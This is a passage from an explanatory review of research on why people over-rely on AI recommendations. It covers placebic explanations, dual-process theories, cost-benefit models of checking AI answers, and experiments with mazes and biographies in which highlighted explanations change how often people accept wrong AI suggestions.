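| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that the app's explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people said that explanations containing nothing about the algorithm had helped them understand it. The explainability heuristic would produce this result, but ten people per group is very few. If empty explanations had no effect on lunch, a split at least as uneven as 0 and 4 would still occur about 9% of the time. All the participants had a background in IT. The stakes were deliberately low, so the experiment couldn't show whether people become more careful when more depends on the answer.

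The empty explanations weren't entirely empty either. One was that people would get the best result if they followed the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is circular, but the promise of the best result is new information to anyone who believes it. The four people who chose the salad after reading the empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother. Three others in that group refused the salad because they found the information insufficient.

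### Larger and less favorable tests

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger test in which 189 people chose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security benefits. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the correct answer. One group saw only the answer. A second group also saw an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". A third group saw a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments.

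On ten further cases without help, people who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years after empty explanations and 2.9 after none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty, which supports part of the account.

However, people who saw empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who saw none. In an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) also found that satisfaction was about the same with no explanations, empty ones ("This move is the most advantageous") and useful ones ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). If people trusted advice just because it came with an explanation, the groups with explanations should have been more satisfied. But both experiments measured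 learning and satisfaction, not whether people accept wrong answers.

*Beyond Satisfaction* also summarizes earlier studies of empty explanations, which had mixed results. In a study by Pias and colleagues, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In one by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations increased trust when people believed a human had written them, but not when people believed a machine had. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave hospital staff suggestions for changing a shift plan, with brief but real reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing". The staff found the suggestions more useful with reasons, but didn't accept them significantly more often.

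Bad explanations can reduce trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or didn't. People who saw the meaningless explanations underestimated the classifier's accuracy. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations never raised people's stated trust, and that random explanations lowered it for the better two of the three classifiers.

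These results are compatible with a modest version of the explainability heuristic. People may give a system credit for explaining itself as long as the explanation doesn't look odd. A hurried reader finds nothing to object to in an empty explanation, but a highlight on a random part of a picture looks wrong at a glance. Even this modest heuristic would be a problem, because many wrong answers come with explanations that look normal.

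*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models, which were used in place of human readers. Explanations of electricity forecasts raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy, and the presence of text mattered more than its content. But language models don't get tired or bored, so the experiment can't show whether lack of motivation has this effect on people.

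### Are there really two kinds of thinking?

Several psychologists doubt that thinking divides into two systems. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009) that two-system theories are vaguely defined and weakly supported by evidence. A vague theory can explain almost any result after the fact. This objection applies especially to research on AI, because experimenters often infer how hard people thought from which answers they accepted.

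David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a more specific objection in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). Two-system theories usually describe one kind of thinking as fast, effortless, unintentional and unconscious, and the other as the opposite. Melnikoff and Bargh found little evidence that these features occur together. An experienced radiologist may spot a tumor in a second with little effort, but the radiologist is intentionally looking for it and examining the content of the scan. Speed alone therefore doesn't show that someone relied on a surface cue.

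Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and can follow the same ones. An officer can apply the rule "trust a model that auditors have approved" in half a second or after an hour with the auditors' report. On this view, the important questions are how people select a rule and whether it suits the situation, and a simple rule that ignores information can be more accurate than a complicated one.

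In 1999, Kruglanski and Erik Thompson also criticized the persuasion models because experimenters usually described the source in a few easy words and presented the arguments at length. Unmotivated people might have relied on the source only because it was quicker to read. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the description of the source long, it influenced people who cared about the topic more than people who didn't. How hard information is to use could matter in the same way for AI. A badge that reads "95% accurate" is easy to use, but working out from a table of test results whether the model is reliable for caretakers takes harder thought.

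Defenders of the two-part view have narrowed their claim. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich proposed in 2013 that the two kinds of thinking are defined by only one difference, whether they need working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind. Speed and the other features often accompany this difference but don't have to. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied in 2018 that Melnikoff and Bargh were criticizing a set of features that most current theorists no longer defend as a package.

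The account of AI explanations can withstand most of this criticism because it doesn't depend on two separate systems in the brain. Petty and Cacioppo treated thinking about a message as a matter of degree, and Chaiken let people use both kinds of processing together. The essential claim is that when people have less motivation or ability to think, the content of an explanation influences them less and easily noticed cues influence them more. Experimenters can test this by varying the quality of explanations along with the stakes or the time available. The placebic studies of AI mostly varied only the explanation. Their results also fit the rival view that people skip an explanation because they expect checking it not to be worth the effort.

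### When a rule of thumb is sound

Nobody can examine every system they use, so people have to rely on rules of thumb to some extent. Liao and Sundar call a heuristic "unfounded" when there is little evidence for it or it is unlikely to hold. The explainability heuristic would be well founded if explanations were available only for competent systems, but software can generate one for almost any model. For example, LIME produced explanations for the husky classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained to be bad.

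How well other rules work depends on who uses them. People often think an AI is competent because it agrees with them. This makes some sense for an expert, whose own judgements are usually right, but a novice who is wrong half the time learns little from agreement.

Trusting a model because a reputable body has audited it can be a good rule for almost anyone. Liao and Varshney suggest that an authorized third party could inspect a model using its explanations and publish an endorsement. People without the time or knowledge to study the explanations could then defer to specialists who had studied them. Liao and Sundar add that the industry should favor signs of quality that are expensive to produce, since a careless company can add a chart much more easily than it can pass an independent audit. They acknowledge that the expense could shut out smaller companies.

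An audit gives the loan officer a good reason to trust the model on most applications, but it can't show that someone typed an extra zero into this one.

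## When is checking an explanation worth the effort?

The loan officer can catch an extra zero by opening the payslip, but may not want to open one for every application. If each check takes two minutes and one application in 500 contains such a mistake, the officer spends more than 16 hours checking for each mistake found. On the cost-benefit account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, and defer when the gain is too small. An officer who defers for this reason may understand the AI's chart and not trust the system any more for providing it.

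### Thinking as a cost

In 1955, Herbert Simon argued that people lack the time, information and mental capacity to always find the best option. Instead, they search until they find one that is good enough, which Simon later called "satisficing". For example, someone selling a house may decide on a minimum price in advance and accept the first offer that meets it.

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people choose between decision strategies. They broke each strategy into small steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers, and measured effort by counting the steps. For example, a thorough way to choose a flat is to score every flat on rent, size and location, weight the scores and add them up. A quicker way is to pick the best flat on whichever feature matters most. In their computer simulations, quick strategies often came close to the accuracy of the thorough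 one with far fewer steps, a balance the researchers called the effort-accuracy trade-off. Under time pressure, the quick strategies could even be more accurate, because there wasn't enough time to finish the thorough one.

If people dislike mental effort, they should avoid it when they have a choice. Wouter Kool, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues tested this in 2010 by letting people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Both decks had simple questions about numbers, but with one deck people had to switch between two kinds of question much more often. People tended to choose the deck with fewer switches. Kool and Botvinick later compared mental effort to paid work, which people do if the reward is high enough.

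Vasconcelos and colleagues applied these ideas to AI explanations. They cite research on older computer aids, which found that people used a way of deciding more when an aid made it easier. By the same logic, an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking easier. People don't have to weigh the effort against the benefit consciously. For example, they rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because the stakes are obvious.

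In earlier experiments, using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who sees a list of a meal's ingredients still has to estimate the calories in each and add them up. If checking saves no effort, an explanation gives people no new reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this could account for many of the disappointing results with explanations.

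### Accepting the answer or solving the task

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple model of this choice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to study overreliance. A person sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or ignores it and solves the task alone. They gain $g$ if the final answer is right and lose $b$ if it is wrong. Solving the task alone also takes effort, which the model counts as a loss of $L$. The AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$, and the person working alone is right with probability $P_H$.

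On average, accepting is worth $P_{AI}\,g-(1-P_{AI})\,b$, and solving is worth $P_H\,g-(1-P_H)\,b-L$. Accepting is therefore at least as good when

$$P_{AI}\ge P_H-\frac{L}{g+b}.$$

If solving the problem took no effort, people would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as accurate as they were. The last term lowers that threshold. Suppose the loan officer is right 85% of the time, $g$ and $b$ are both 1, and $L$ is 0.2. The threshold is then $0.85-0.2/2=0.75$. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting its answer is worth 0.6 and solving is worth 0.5, so the officer does better by deferring even though the AI is less accurate than they are.

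Bansal and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the person is never wrong but solving the problem lowers their payoff by 0.5. The threshold is again 0.75, so this person should accept answers from an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time.

Holstein and colleagues stress that this can happen even when people are fully rational and know exactly how accurate the AI is. Higher stakes reduce the effect. If a right answer were worth 20 more to the officer than a wrong one, instead of 2 more, the threshold would be 0.84. A bonus for solving tasks correctly without the AI could remove the effect, and Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses in an experiment.

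### Adding the option to check

The two-option model leaves out explanations, because a person who doesn't accept the answer starts from scratch. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the option of checking. In its model, a worker who finds an error in the AI's output redoes the task alone.

In a simplified version, reading the explanation costs $k$ and reveals a share $d$ of the AI's errors. Assume that readers never reject a right answer, and that they are as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on any others. Reading then beats accepting when

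$$k<(1-P_{AI})\,d\,[P_H(g+b)-L].$$

The first two terms give the chance that the AI is wrong and the reader notices. The bracket is what the reader gains by replacing a wrong answer with their own attempt. For the loan officer, this gain is $0.85\times2-0.2=1.5$.

Suppose one unit is worth ten minutes of the officer's time. Being right rather than wrong is then worth 20 minutes, and solving the task takes two minutes. The table gives the most time worth spending on a check, using made-up values for the AI's accuracy and the share of errors caught.

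| AI accuracy | Errors caught by checking | Highest worthwhile cost | In time | Final accuracy if the officer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.27 | 2 min 42 s | 95.3% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.15 | 1 min 30 s | 88.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 0.027 | 16 s | 99.5% |

When the explanation exposes 90% of errors, checking can be worthwhile even if it takes longer than the two minutes needed to solve the task. The officer who checks is then right 95.3% of the time, more often than either the officer or the AI alone. When the explanation exposes only half of the errors, checking is worthwhile only if it is quicker than solving the task.

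An explanation that is quick to read may not be worth reading. Suppose a highlighted phrase takes ten seconds to read but exposes only 5% of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 80% of the time and catching an error saves 15 minutes, reading the phrase saves only nine seconds on average. Shortening an explanation makes it faster to check, but may also remove the details that would have revealed a mistake.

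Small differences in skill can also have large effects on how much checking is worthwhile. If a check takes 90 seconds, an officer who would catch 51% of errors does best to check every answer, while one who would catch 49% does best to check none. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps in their fuller model, where workers also decide how much effort to put into each check.

A decision can also matter more to the employer than to the worker. Suppose the officer would catch half of the errors of an AI that is right 80% of the time, and that the bank has ten times as much at stake as the officer. The officer would be willing to spend up to 90 seconds on a check, but the bank would want them to spend up to about 17 minutes. The bank can therefore get less checking than it wants even if everyone is unbiased and well informed.

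### How better AI makes checking less worthwhile

If an AI makes a tenth as many errors, each check is worth a tenth as much, because the explanation exposes errors just as well but there are fewer to expose. In the table, raising the AI's accuracy from 80% to 98% cuts the time worth spending on a check from 2 minutes 42 seconds to 16 seconds. For a check to be as valuable as before, being right would have to matter ten times as much.

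A more accurate AI can make final decisions worse. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 90% of errors. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the officer checks every answer and makes 47 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. If the AI improves to 94%, a check is worth only 49 seconds of the officer's time, less than the minute it takes, so the officer stops checking and makes 60 mistakes. The officer is still better off, because the time saved is worth more to them than avoiding the extra mistakes. Huang and colleagues likewise find that a better AI can reduce the value of some workers' output to their employer.

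False alarms make checking a very accurate AI even less attractive. Each time the officer wrongly rejects a right answer, they spend two minutes redoing the task and have a 15% chance of getting it wrong, a combined loss equivalent to five minutes. If they wrongly reject 10% of right answers, checking the AI that is right 80% of the time is still worthwhile if it takes up to 2 minutes 18 seconds. But with the AI that is right 98% of the time, the losses from false alarms exceed the savings from caught errors, so checking does harm even if it takes no time.

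But the officer can check some answers more carefully than others. An AI that is right 98% of the time overall might be right on 99.5% of the cases where it is confident and 84.5% of the rest. If it is confident on 900 of 1,000 applications, the other 100 contain 15.5 of its 20 expected errors. A check that catches 90% of errors is worth about two minutes of the officer's time on each of those 100 applications, but only four seconds on each of the others. This depends on the AI giving reliable confidence scores, which both Bansal and Holstein assume in their models.

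Bansal and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue that the most accurate AI isn't always the most useful. Improving an AI on cases that people will solve themselves doesn't help the human-AI team, so the researchers trained models to do well on the cases where people would accept the answer, with mixed results. On data about hospital deaths, their method lowered one model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but raised the team's expected score, calculated from the model's own probabilities, from 0.694 to 0.760. When the researchers instead scored the final decisions as right or wrong, the team's score fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

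*When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent's work, argues that once errors are rare, the purpose of occasional checks becomes keeping people's trust in line with the agent's actual performance and preventing complacency. Counting only the errors that checks find would miss these benefits. The paper also suggests studying compulsory checks on high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems.

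### When attention is limited

How much a person gives up by checking also depends on what else they could be doing. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers of research papers, who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it without checking. Readers gain $V$ from using a correct result and lose $D$ from using an incorrect one. They give up $c$ to verify a result, and verification always reveals whether it is correct. Readers use the author's reputation to estimate the chance that a paper is correct.

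Verifying a paper beats ignoring it when the chance that it is correct is at least $c/V$, and beats trusting it when that chance is below $1-c/D$. If $V$ is 1 and $D$ is 2, readers should verify when the chance is at least $c$ but below $1-c/2$.

| Cost of verification | Ignore the paper | Verify it | Trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Below 20% likely to be correct | 20% to 90% | 90% and above |
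| 0.5 | Below 50% | 50% to 75% | 75% and above |
| 0.67 or more | Below 67% | Never | 67% and above |

Checking an explanation is most valuable when the reader is unsure whether to use the AI's answer. For the loan officer, a check that catches 90% of errors is most valuable when the AI is right 75% of the time, because accepting its answer and doing the task alone are then equally attractive. If the AI is much less accurate than that, the officer may as well do the task alone.

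In Kuhle's model, what a reader gives up to verify a paper depends on how many other papers compete for their attention. AI makes papers easier to write, so more of them compete, and each check displaces another. Readers verify as many papers as before, but a shrinking share of the total. If writing took no effort, nearly every decision to use a paper would depend on the author's reputation. But if AI reduced the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, readers would verify papers by a wider range of authors. An explanation helps in this way only if it saves the reader time.

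The model also shows that the cost-benefit and rule-of-thumb accounts are compatible. A reader may decide that checking isn't worthwhile and then use reputation to decide whom to trust. The accounts differ on whether easier checking would help. It should help people who defer because checking takes too long, but it may not help those who use the explainability heuristic, because they may never start checking.

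Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use another model of limited attention, called rational inattention, in which people choose how much information to take in and pay for each unit with mental effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, an incorrect one is worth 0, and each unit of information costs $\lambda$. As Boyacı and colleagues prove, a person facing a yes-or-no question makes no effort if they are already at least this sure of the answer:

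$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda}+1}.$$

The threshold is 88% if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and 73% if $\lambda$ is 1. Someone who starts out 80% sure will therefore keep thinking until they are 88% sure in the first case, but will not think further in the second. This resembles Simon's idea of stopping when an answer is good enough, except that the person sets the standard by weighing the effort of further thought against its benefits.

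Accurate advice can also make people think more. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and 20% of a doctor's patients have a disease. Without a machine, the doctor is already 80% sure that each patient is healthy, so they make no effort and miss every case. A machine then correctly rules out the disease in 60% of patients. Half of the remaining patients have the disease, so examining them carefully becomes worth the effort. The doctor's overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89%. But the doctor, who previously diagnosed nobody, now wrongly tells about 5% of all patients that they have the disease.

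Boyacı and colleagues find that machine input increases effort when people's mental capacity is most limited, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. However, the machine in their main model gives incomplete information that is never wrong, so the model shows how advice can direct attention but not whether people will catch an AI's mistakes.

*PA-User* (2026) simulates people who accept, verify or discard AI-generated content with a limited budget of effort. Each verification leaves less effort for later items, so a simulated user may check early answers but not equally doubtful ones later. The effort needed to verify an answer also depends on circumstances outside the AI system. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that unreliable internet access, expensive mobile data and paywalled sources make answers slower and harder to verify. For example, a university employee may be able to check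 a claim in a minute by following a link to a journal article that other people can't open.

### What the calculation leaves out

People have to guess most of the numbers in these models. An officer who thinks the AI is right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, will spend 16 seconds on a check instead of 2 minutes 42 seconds. People may also not know whether an explanation would reveal an error until they have read it. Early checks are also useful because they teach people how accurate the AI is, but a model of a single decision leaves out this benefit.

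The AI's errors may also be concentrated on cases that people find difficult. If the officer could solve only half of the cases the AI gets wrong, the limit in the table's first row would fall from 2 minutes 42 seconds to about 1 minute 26 seconds. On a yes-or-no question, an officer who spots an error doesn't have to redo the task, so the limit rises to 3 minutes 36 seconds.

Effort is not always unpleasant, and people with a high need for cognition may mind checking less than their colleagues do. Checking can also maintain skills that the officer will need when the AI fails. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that biases and attitudes to risk can lead people to make different choices from those the model predicts.

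The hardest problem is that nobody can directly observe how burdensome people find mental effort. Inferring it from whether they checked would be circular. Researchers instead have to vary the difficulty of checking or the reward for being right and predict what people will do, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did in their maze experiments.

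## What happens when explanations are made easier or harder to check?

If people defer because checking takes too much effort, then larger rewards for being right and explanations that are easier to check should both reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 online workers. The researchers chose mazes because they could make them much harder to solve while keeping the AI's explanation easy to follow.

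### Mazes of three sizes

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Some participants saw only this suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted in red. The route stayed in the open passages when the suggestion was right and went through a wall when it was wrong, so anyone who followed the red line closely could catch every mistake without solving the maze.

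The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). Six workers tried them in advance. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one failed. People in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time, so the researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%.

The researchers also tried to keep trust in the AI from affecting the results. They gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions" and didn't reveal how accurate it was. Participants first practised alone and with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they were right. This feedback stopped when the main test began.

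In the first study, 170 people worked on 30 easy and medium mazes, and another 170 worked on 15 hard ones. Half of each group saw highlighted routes. The journal paper reports its results mainly as differences in log-odds, which are hard to picture. An earlier account of the same study, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), gives enough of the statistical model to work out percentages. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The table shows the share of wrong suggestions that a typical participant would accept on a typical maze. These estimates may differ somewhat from the raw averages.

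| Maze | Overreliance without an explanation | Overreliance with a highlighted route |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Medium | 20% | 9% |
| Hard | 67% | 27% |

Highlighting made a large difference in hard mazes. The typical participant still accepted about a quarter of the wrong suggestions, even though each came with a line drawn through a wall.

The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but didn't find a reliable one. Overreliance fell from 20% to 9%, but the 95% interval around the estimated effect runs from a slight increase to a much larger drop. The researchers suggest that the medium mazes weren't hard enough for highlighting to save much effort. However, the intervals for medium and hard mazes overlap so much that the study doesn't show that highlighting helps more in hard mazes, and it may help in both.

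The result for easy mazes is less informative than it seems, because hardly anyone accepted a wrong suggestion in them and highlighting had almost no overreliance to reduce. Vasconcelos and colleagues take the result as reproducing earlier experiments in which explanations made no difference, but in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people accepted 37% to 52% of wrong answers even with explanations.

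In an additional analysis, highlighting also made people more accurate on hard mazes. Because the AI was wrong on a fifth of the mazes, cutting overreliance from 67% to 27% can add at most 8 percentage points to accuracy. The gain from catching errors would be smaller, since people who reject a wrong exit still have to find the right one.

The researchers also expected highlighting to have less effect on people with a high need for cognition, who might check the AI's answer anyway. They found no sign of this in hard mazes, but they did find it in medium ones in an unplanned analysis.

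### The same route in words

In the second study, 170 new participants saw the AI's route as written directions beside the maze, such as "left, up, right, up". The researchers compared them with the people who had seen the route highlighted with a red line. The directions contained the same information, but participants had to match each word to a square in the maze.

People accepted more wrong suggestions with written directions than with highlighting, in both medium and hard mazes. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (the number accepted for each one rejected) were about five times as high. Overreliance in hard mazes was 27% with highlighting, so five times the odds would put it at about 65% with written directions, almost the same as with no explanation. The researchers found no difference in overreliance between written directions and no explanation in mazes of any size.

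This comparison is useful because the two explanations gave the same information but took different amounts of effort to use. It also counts against the explainability heuristic, at least in this setting. If people trusted the AI more simply because it gave an explanation, they should have accepted more wrong suggestions with written directions than with no explanation, and they did not. But the participants had already seen the AI make mistakes during practice, which may have weakened any such effect.

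The study doesn't show whether higher overreliance means that fewer people tried to check or that more people tried and failed, because the researchers measured overreliance only by which exit people chose. Someone might follow the directions carefully through a 50-by-50 maze, lose their place and miss the wall. The researchers also asked participants how they had used the AI, but didn't use the answers in their analysis of written directions.

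### Marking the mistake

The third study instead used explanations that made mistakes as obvious as possible, with 31 new participants. All the mazes were hard. For 16 people, the red line stopped when it reached a wall, and for the other 15, it continued in blue on the far side.

The people who saw the blue line accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that there may be no level of overreliance that explanations cannot reduce. Stopping the line at the wall also led to less overreliance than written directions or no explanation, but not clearly less than the full red line.

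Fifteen people are too few to show that overreliance would stay at zero. If 18% of people would accept at least one wrong suggestion under these conditions, a sample of 15 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

The blue line is also an odd explanation because it amounts to a warning that the AI is wrong. A real system that could detect its route crossing a wall could look for another route instead of recommending the exit. Since blue appeared only when the suggestion was wrong, people could learn to reject any suggestion with blue in it without looking at the maze. The result shows that people will reject an answer when the screen makes its error obvious, but it gives little guidance on how to make errors obvious when the AI hasn't detected them.

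### Paying people to be right

The fourth study changed the reward instead of the explanation. The 114 participants worked on hard mazes, earning 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other. The higher rate could roughly double their base payment of $4. Half of the participants saw highlighted routes, and the other half saw only the AI's suggestion.

Making the bonus 50 times larger cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5. Someone who accepted 67% of wrong suggestions would then accept about 45%. Highlighting the route, which made mistakes easier to spot, had a much larger effect in the same study, cutting the odds by a factor of about 12.

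This result is the best evidence in the series that overreliance is partly a choice. The mazes and explanations stayed the same, so a higher bonus couldn't have made anyone better able to check the suggestions. But people may not have put the extra effort into the explanations. Those who saw only the suggestion could have put it into solving the maze, and the main analysis combined them with those who saw highlighting. Later experiments have varied rewards in other ways, with less consistent results.

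### What an explanation is worth to people

In the fifth study, 76 people chose how much pay they would give up to have an explanation. The researchers adapted cognitive effort discounting, which measures how unpleasant people find a demanding task by offering them less money for an easier one.

Participants first worked on several mazes with an AI that explained its suggestions. They then made five choices between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with the suggestion and its explanation for fewer credits. The first offer for the option with the explanation was 50 credits. The next offer was lower if a participant accepted and higher if they refused. Each new offer was halfway between the highest amount they had refused and the lowest they had accepted, so the offers approached the amount that made both options seem equally good.

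The table shows how this might go for someone who is willing to give up about a quarter of the pay.

| Choice | Credits with the explanation | Credits without it | What the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | Without |
| 2 | 75 | 100 | With |
| 3 | 62.5 | 100 | Without |
| 4 | 68.75 | 100 | Without |
| 5 | 71.875 | 100 | Without |

This person accepts 75 credits but refuses 71.875, so the procedure uses the midpoint, about 73.4. The explanation is worth 100 minus that amount, or about 26.6 credits.

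Half of the participants compared different kinds of explanations in medium mazes. They valued highlighting at about 25 credits and written directions at about 7, a difference of about 19. The other half compared mazes of different sizes, all with highlighting. They valued highlighting at about 27 credits in medium mazes and 10 in easy ones, a difference of about 17. These sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents in medium mazes and 5 cents in easy ones.

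These valuations fit the cost-benefit account, since someone who intended to accept the AI's suggestion regardless would have no reason to give up pay for highlighting. People also seem to have valued highlighting mainly for the work it saved. In the first study, it cut overreliance in medium mazes from 20% to 9%. With an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time, that would raise accuracy by about 2 percentage points, worth about 2 of the 100 credits. Most of the 27 credits must therefore reflect something else, such as saved time and effort or greater confidence in the answer.

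But the study measured what people would pay for an explanation, not how they used it. Vasconcelos and colleagues take the match between these valuations and the earlier results as evidence that people decide strategically when to rely on AI. The match is only between averages for different groups, so it doesn't show that the people who valued an explanation most also used it to catch errors.

### Why mazes may be a special case

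In the maze studies, every wrong suggestion came with a visible error in its explanation, and every right one came with a valid route. People were therefore always right to reject a suggestion whose line crossed a wall. Real explanations are rarely this reliable. Real systems sometimes give the right answer with a bad explanation, and people who reject those answers will underrely on the AI. The maze studies couldn't measure how often that would happen.

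The same researchers had first tried a different task in two earlier studies. People answered questions about Wikipedia text while an AI highlighted the passage containing its answer. Easy questions came with one paragraph of text and hard ones with five. The predicted effects didn't appear, and the researchers stopped both studies early without reporting the figures. They think the longer text added little work because people could skim it for key words. Among people who had the longer text and no highlighting, 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other said they had skimmed, scanned or searched.

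This doesn't contradict the cost-benefit account, which predicts little benefit from an explanation that saves little effort. But the researchers found support for the account only after switching to a task that suited it better. In pilots for the maze studies, the results also changed with small details of the screen, such as whether it showed a progress bar or gave the AI a name.

Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, which might have made checking feel like less of a burden than it would at work. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence that someone had validated the tool.

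In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do, and said, "Maybe we need to build some."

### Hard to solve or hard to decide

A highlighted word in a text reveals much less than a line through a wall. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested highlighting, the more common kind of explanation, and found what looks like the opposite pattern. Highlighting seemed to help with easy decisions but not with hard ones.

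The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw the words that LIME identified as counting most for and against the suggestion. Each participant judged 19 biographies with the AI's help, and the AI was wrong on 5 of them.

The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. If $a$ is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

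$$\text{difficulty} = 1-\frac{a-0.2}{0.8}.$$

The score is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.5 if 60% choose the same answer, and 1 if people spread their answers evenly across the five professions. The researchers classed biographies as easy if they scored below 0.25 and hard if above 0.5.

The table shows how often people chose the AI's wrong answer, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model. The first column of figures is for people who hadn't seen the AI's answer.

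| Difficulty | No AI | AI's answer only | AI's answer with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard | 51% | 74% | 77% |

People followed the AI's mistakes more often as the decisions became harder, and highlighting didn't help with the hardest ones. The benefit for easy decisions is less certain. Across the 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong, the effect of highlighting changed with difficulty ($p=0.039$), but it wasn't significant when easy, medium and hard biographies were tested separately. The easy and hard groups contained only three biographies each, and the analysis didn't allow for chance differences between biographies, so a different selection might have given a different result.

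On the hard biographies, people working without AI picked the AI's wrong answer about half the time. The AI raised that share by about 25 percentage points, to 74%. All of that 74% would normally count as overreliance, but most of it wasn't due to the AI.

Some of these answers were hardly mistakes in reasoning, since a participant could read a biography carefully and still agree with the AI. One biography described a woman who had studied psychology and organizational behavior and "served as a professor of public policy at Harvard for 10 years". The AI answered "professor", but the correct answer in the data was "psychologist".

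Zhang and colleagues explain that difficulty means something different in the two experiments. A large maze is hard because finding the route takes a long search, but it has one right exit that a patient person can find. An ambiguous biography is hard because it fits more than one profession. It takes no longer to read than a clear one, and rereading it may not show which profession is correct.

An explanation can save people the work of searching but still leave them unsure how to judge the evidence. The highlighted route lets someone check the answer to a large maze without solving it themselves. When words are highlighted in an ambiguous biography, the reader still faces the same decision as before. The table compares these cases.

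| Task and explanation | Difficulty of the task | What the person has to do to check | Change in overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted route | Short search | Follow a short line | None, as there was almost none to begin with |
| Large maze, highlighted route | Long search | Follow a longer line | 67% to 27% |
| Large maze, written directions | Long search | Match every word to a square | No clear change |
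| Clear biography, highlighted words | Little doubt | Compare the words with an answer they probably know | 21% to 13%, but uncertain |
| Ambiguous biography, highlighted words | Real doubt between answers | Make the same decision again | 74% to 77%, no clear change |

In the model of the loan officer's choice, the same distinction is between the effort of checking, $k$, and the share of the AI's errors that checking reveals, $d$. Highlighting a route lowers $k$, and anyone who follows the line can still see every error. With an ambiguous biography, the main problem is that $d$ is small.

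It is unclear why highlighting would help with easy biographies, since people working alone chose the AI's wrong answer only 4% of the time. They chose it 21% of the time after seeing it, so seeing it must have led some of them to abandon their own judgement or skim the text. The highlighted words may have drawn them back to the text, where they could see the AI's mistake.

### Explanations that prove the answer

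Fok and Weld's general account of these differences is that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check whether the AI's answer is correct.

They compare the highlighted route to what computer scientists call a certificate, which makes a solution quick to check even when finding it would take a long time. For example, suppose you want to color the dots in a network with three colors so that no two connected dots match. Finding such a coloring may mean trying an enormous number of combinations, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once.

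On this view, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. In the maze studies, the AI was simulated, so the red lines didn't record any real reasoning, but they still helped people catch mistakes. Conversely, a list of every numerical weight in a large model may describe its workings exactly and still be useless to someone who wants to know whether its answer is right.

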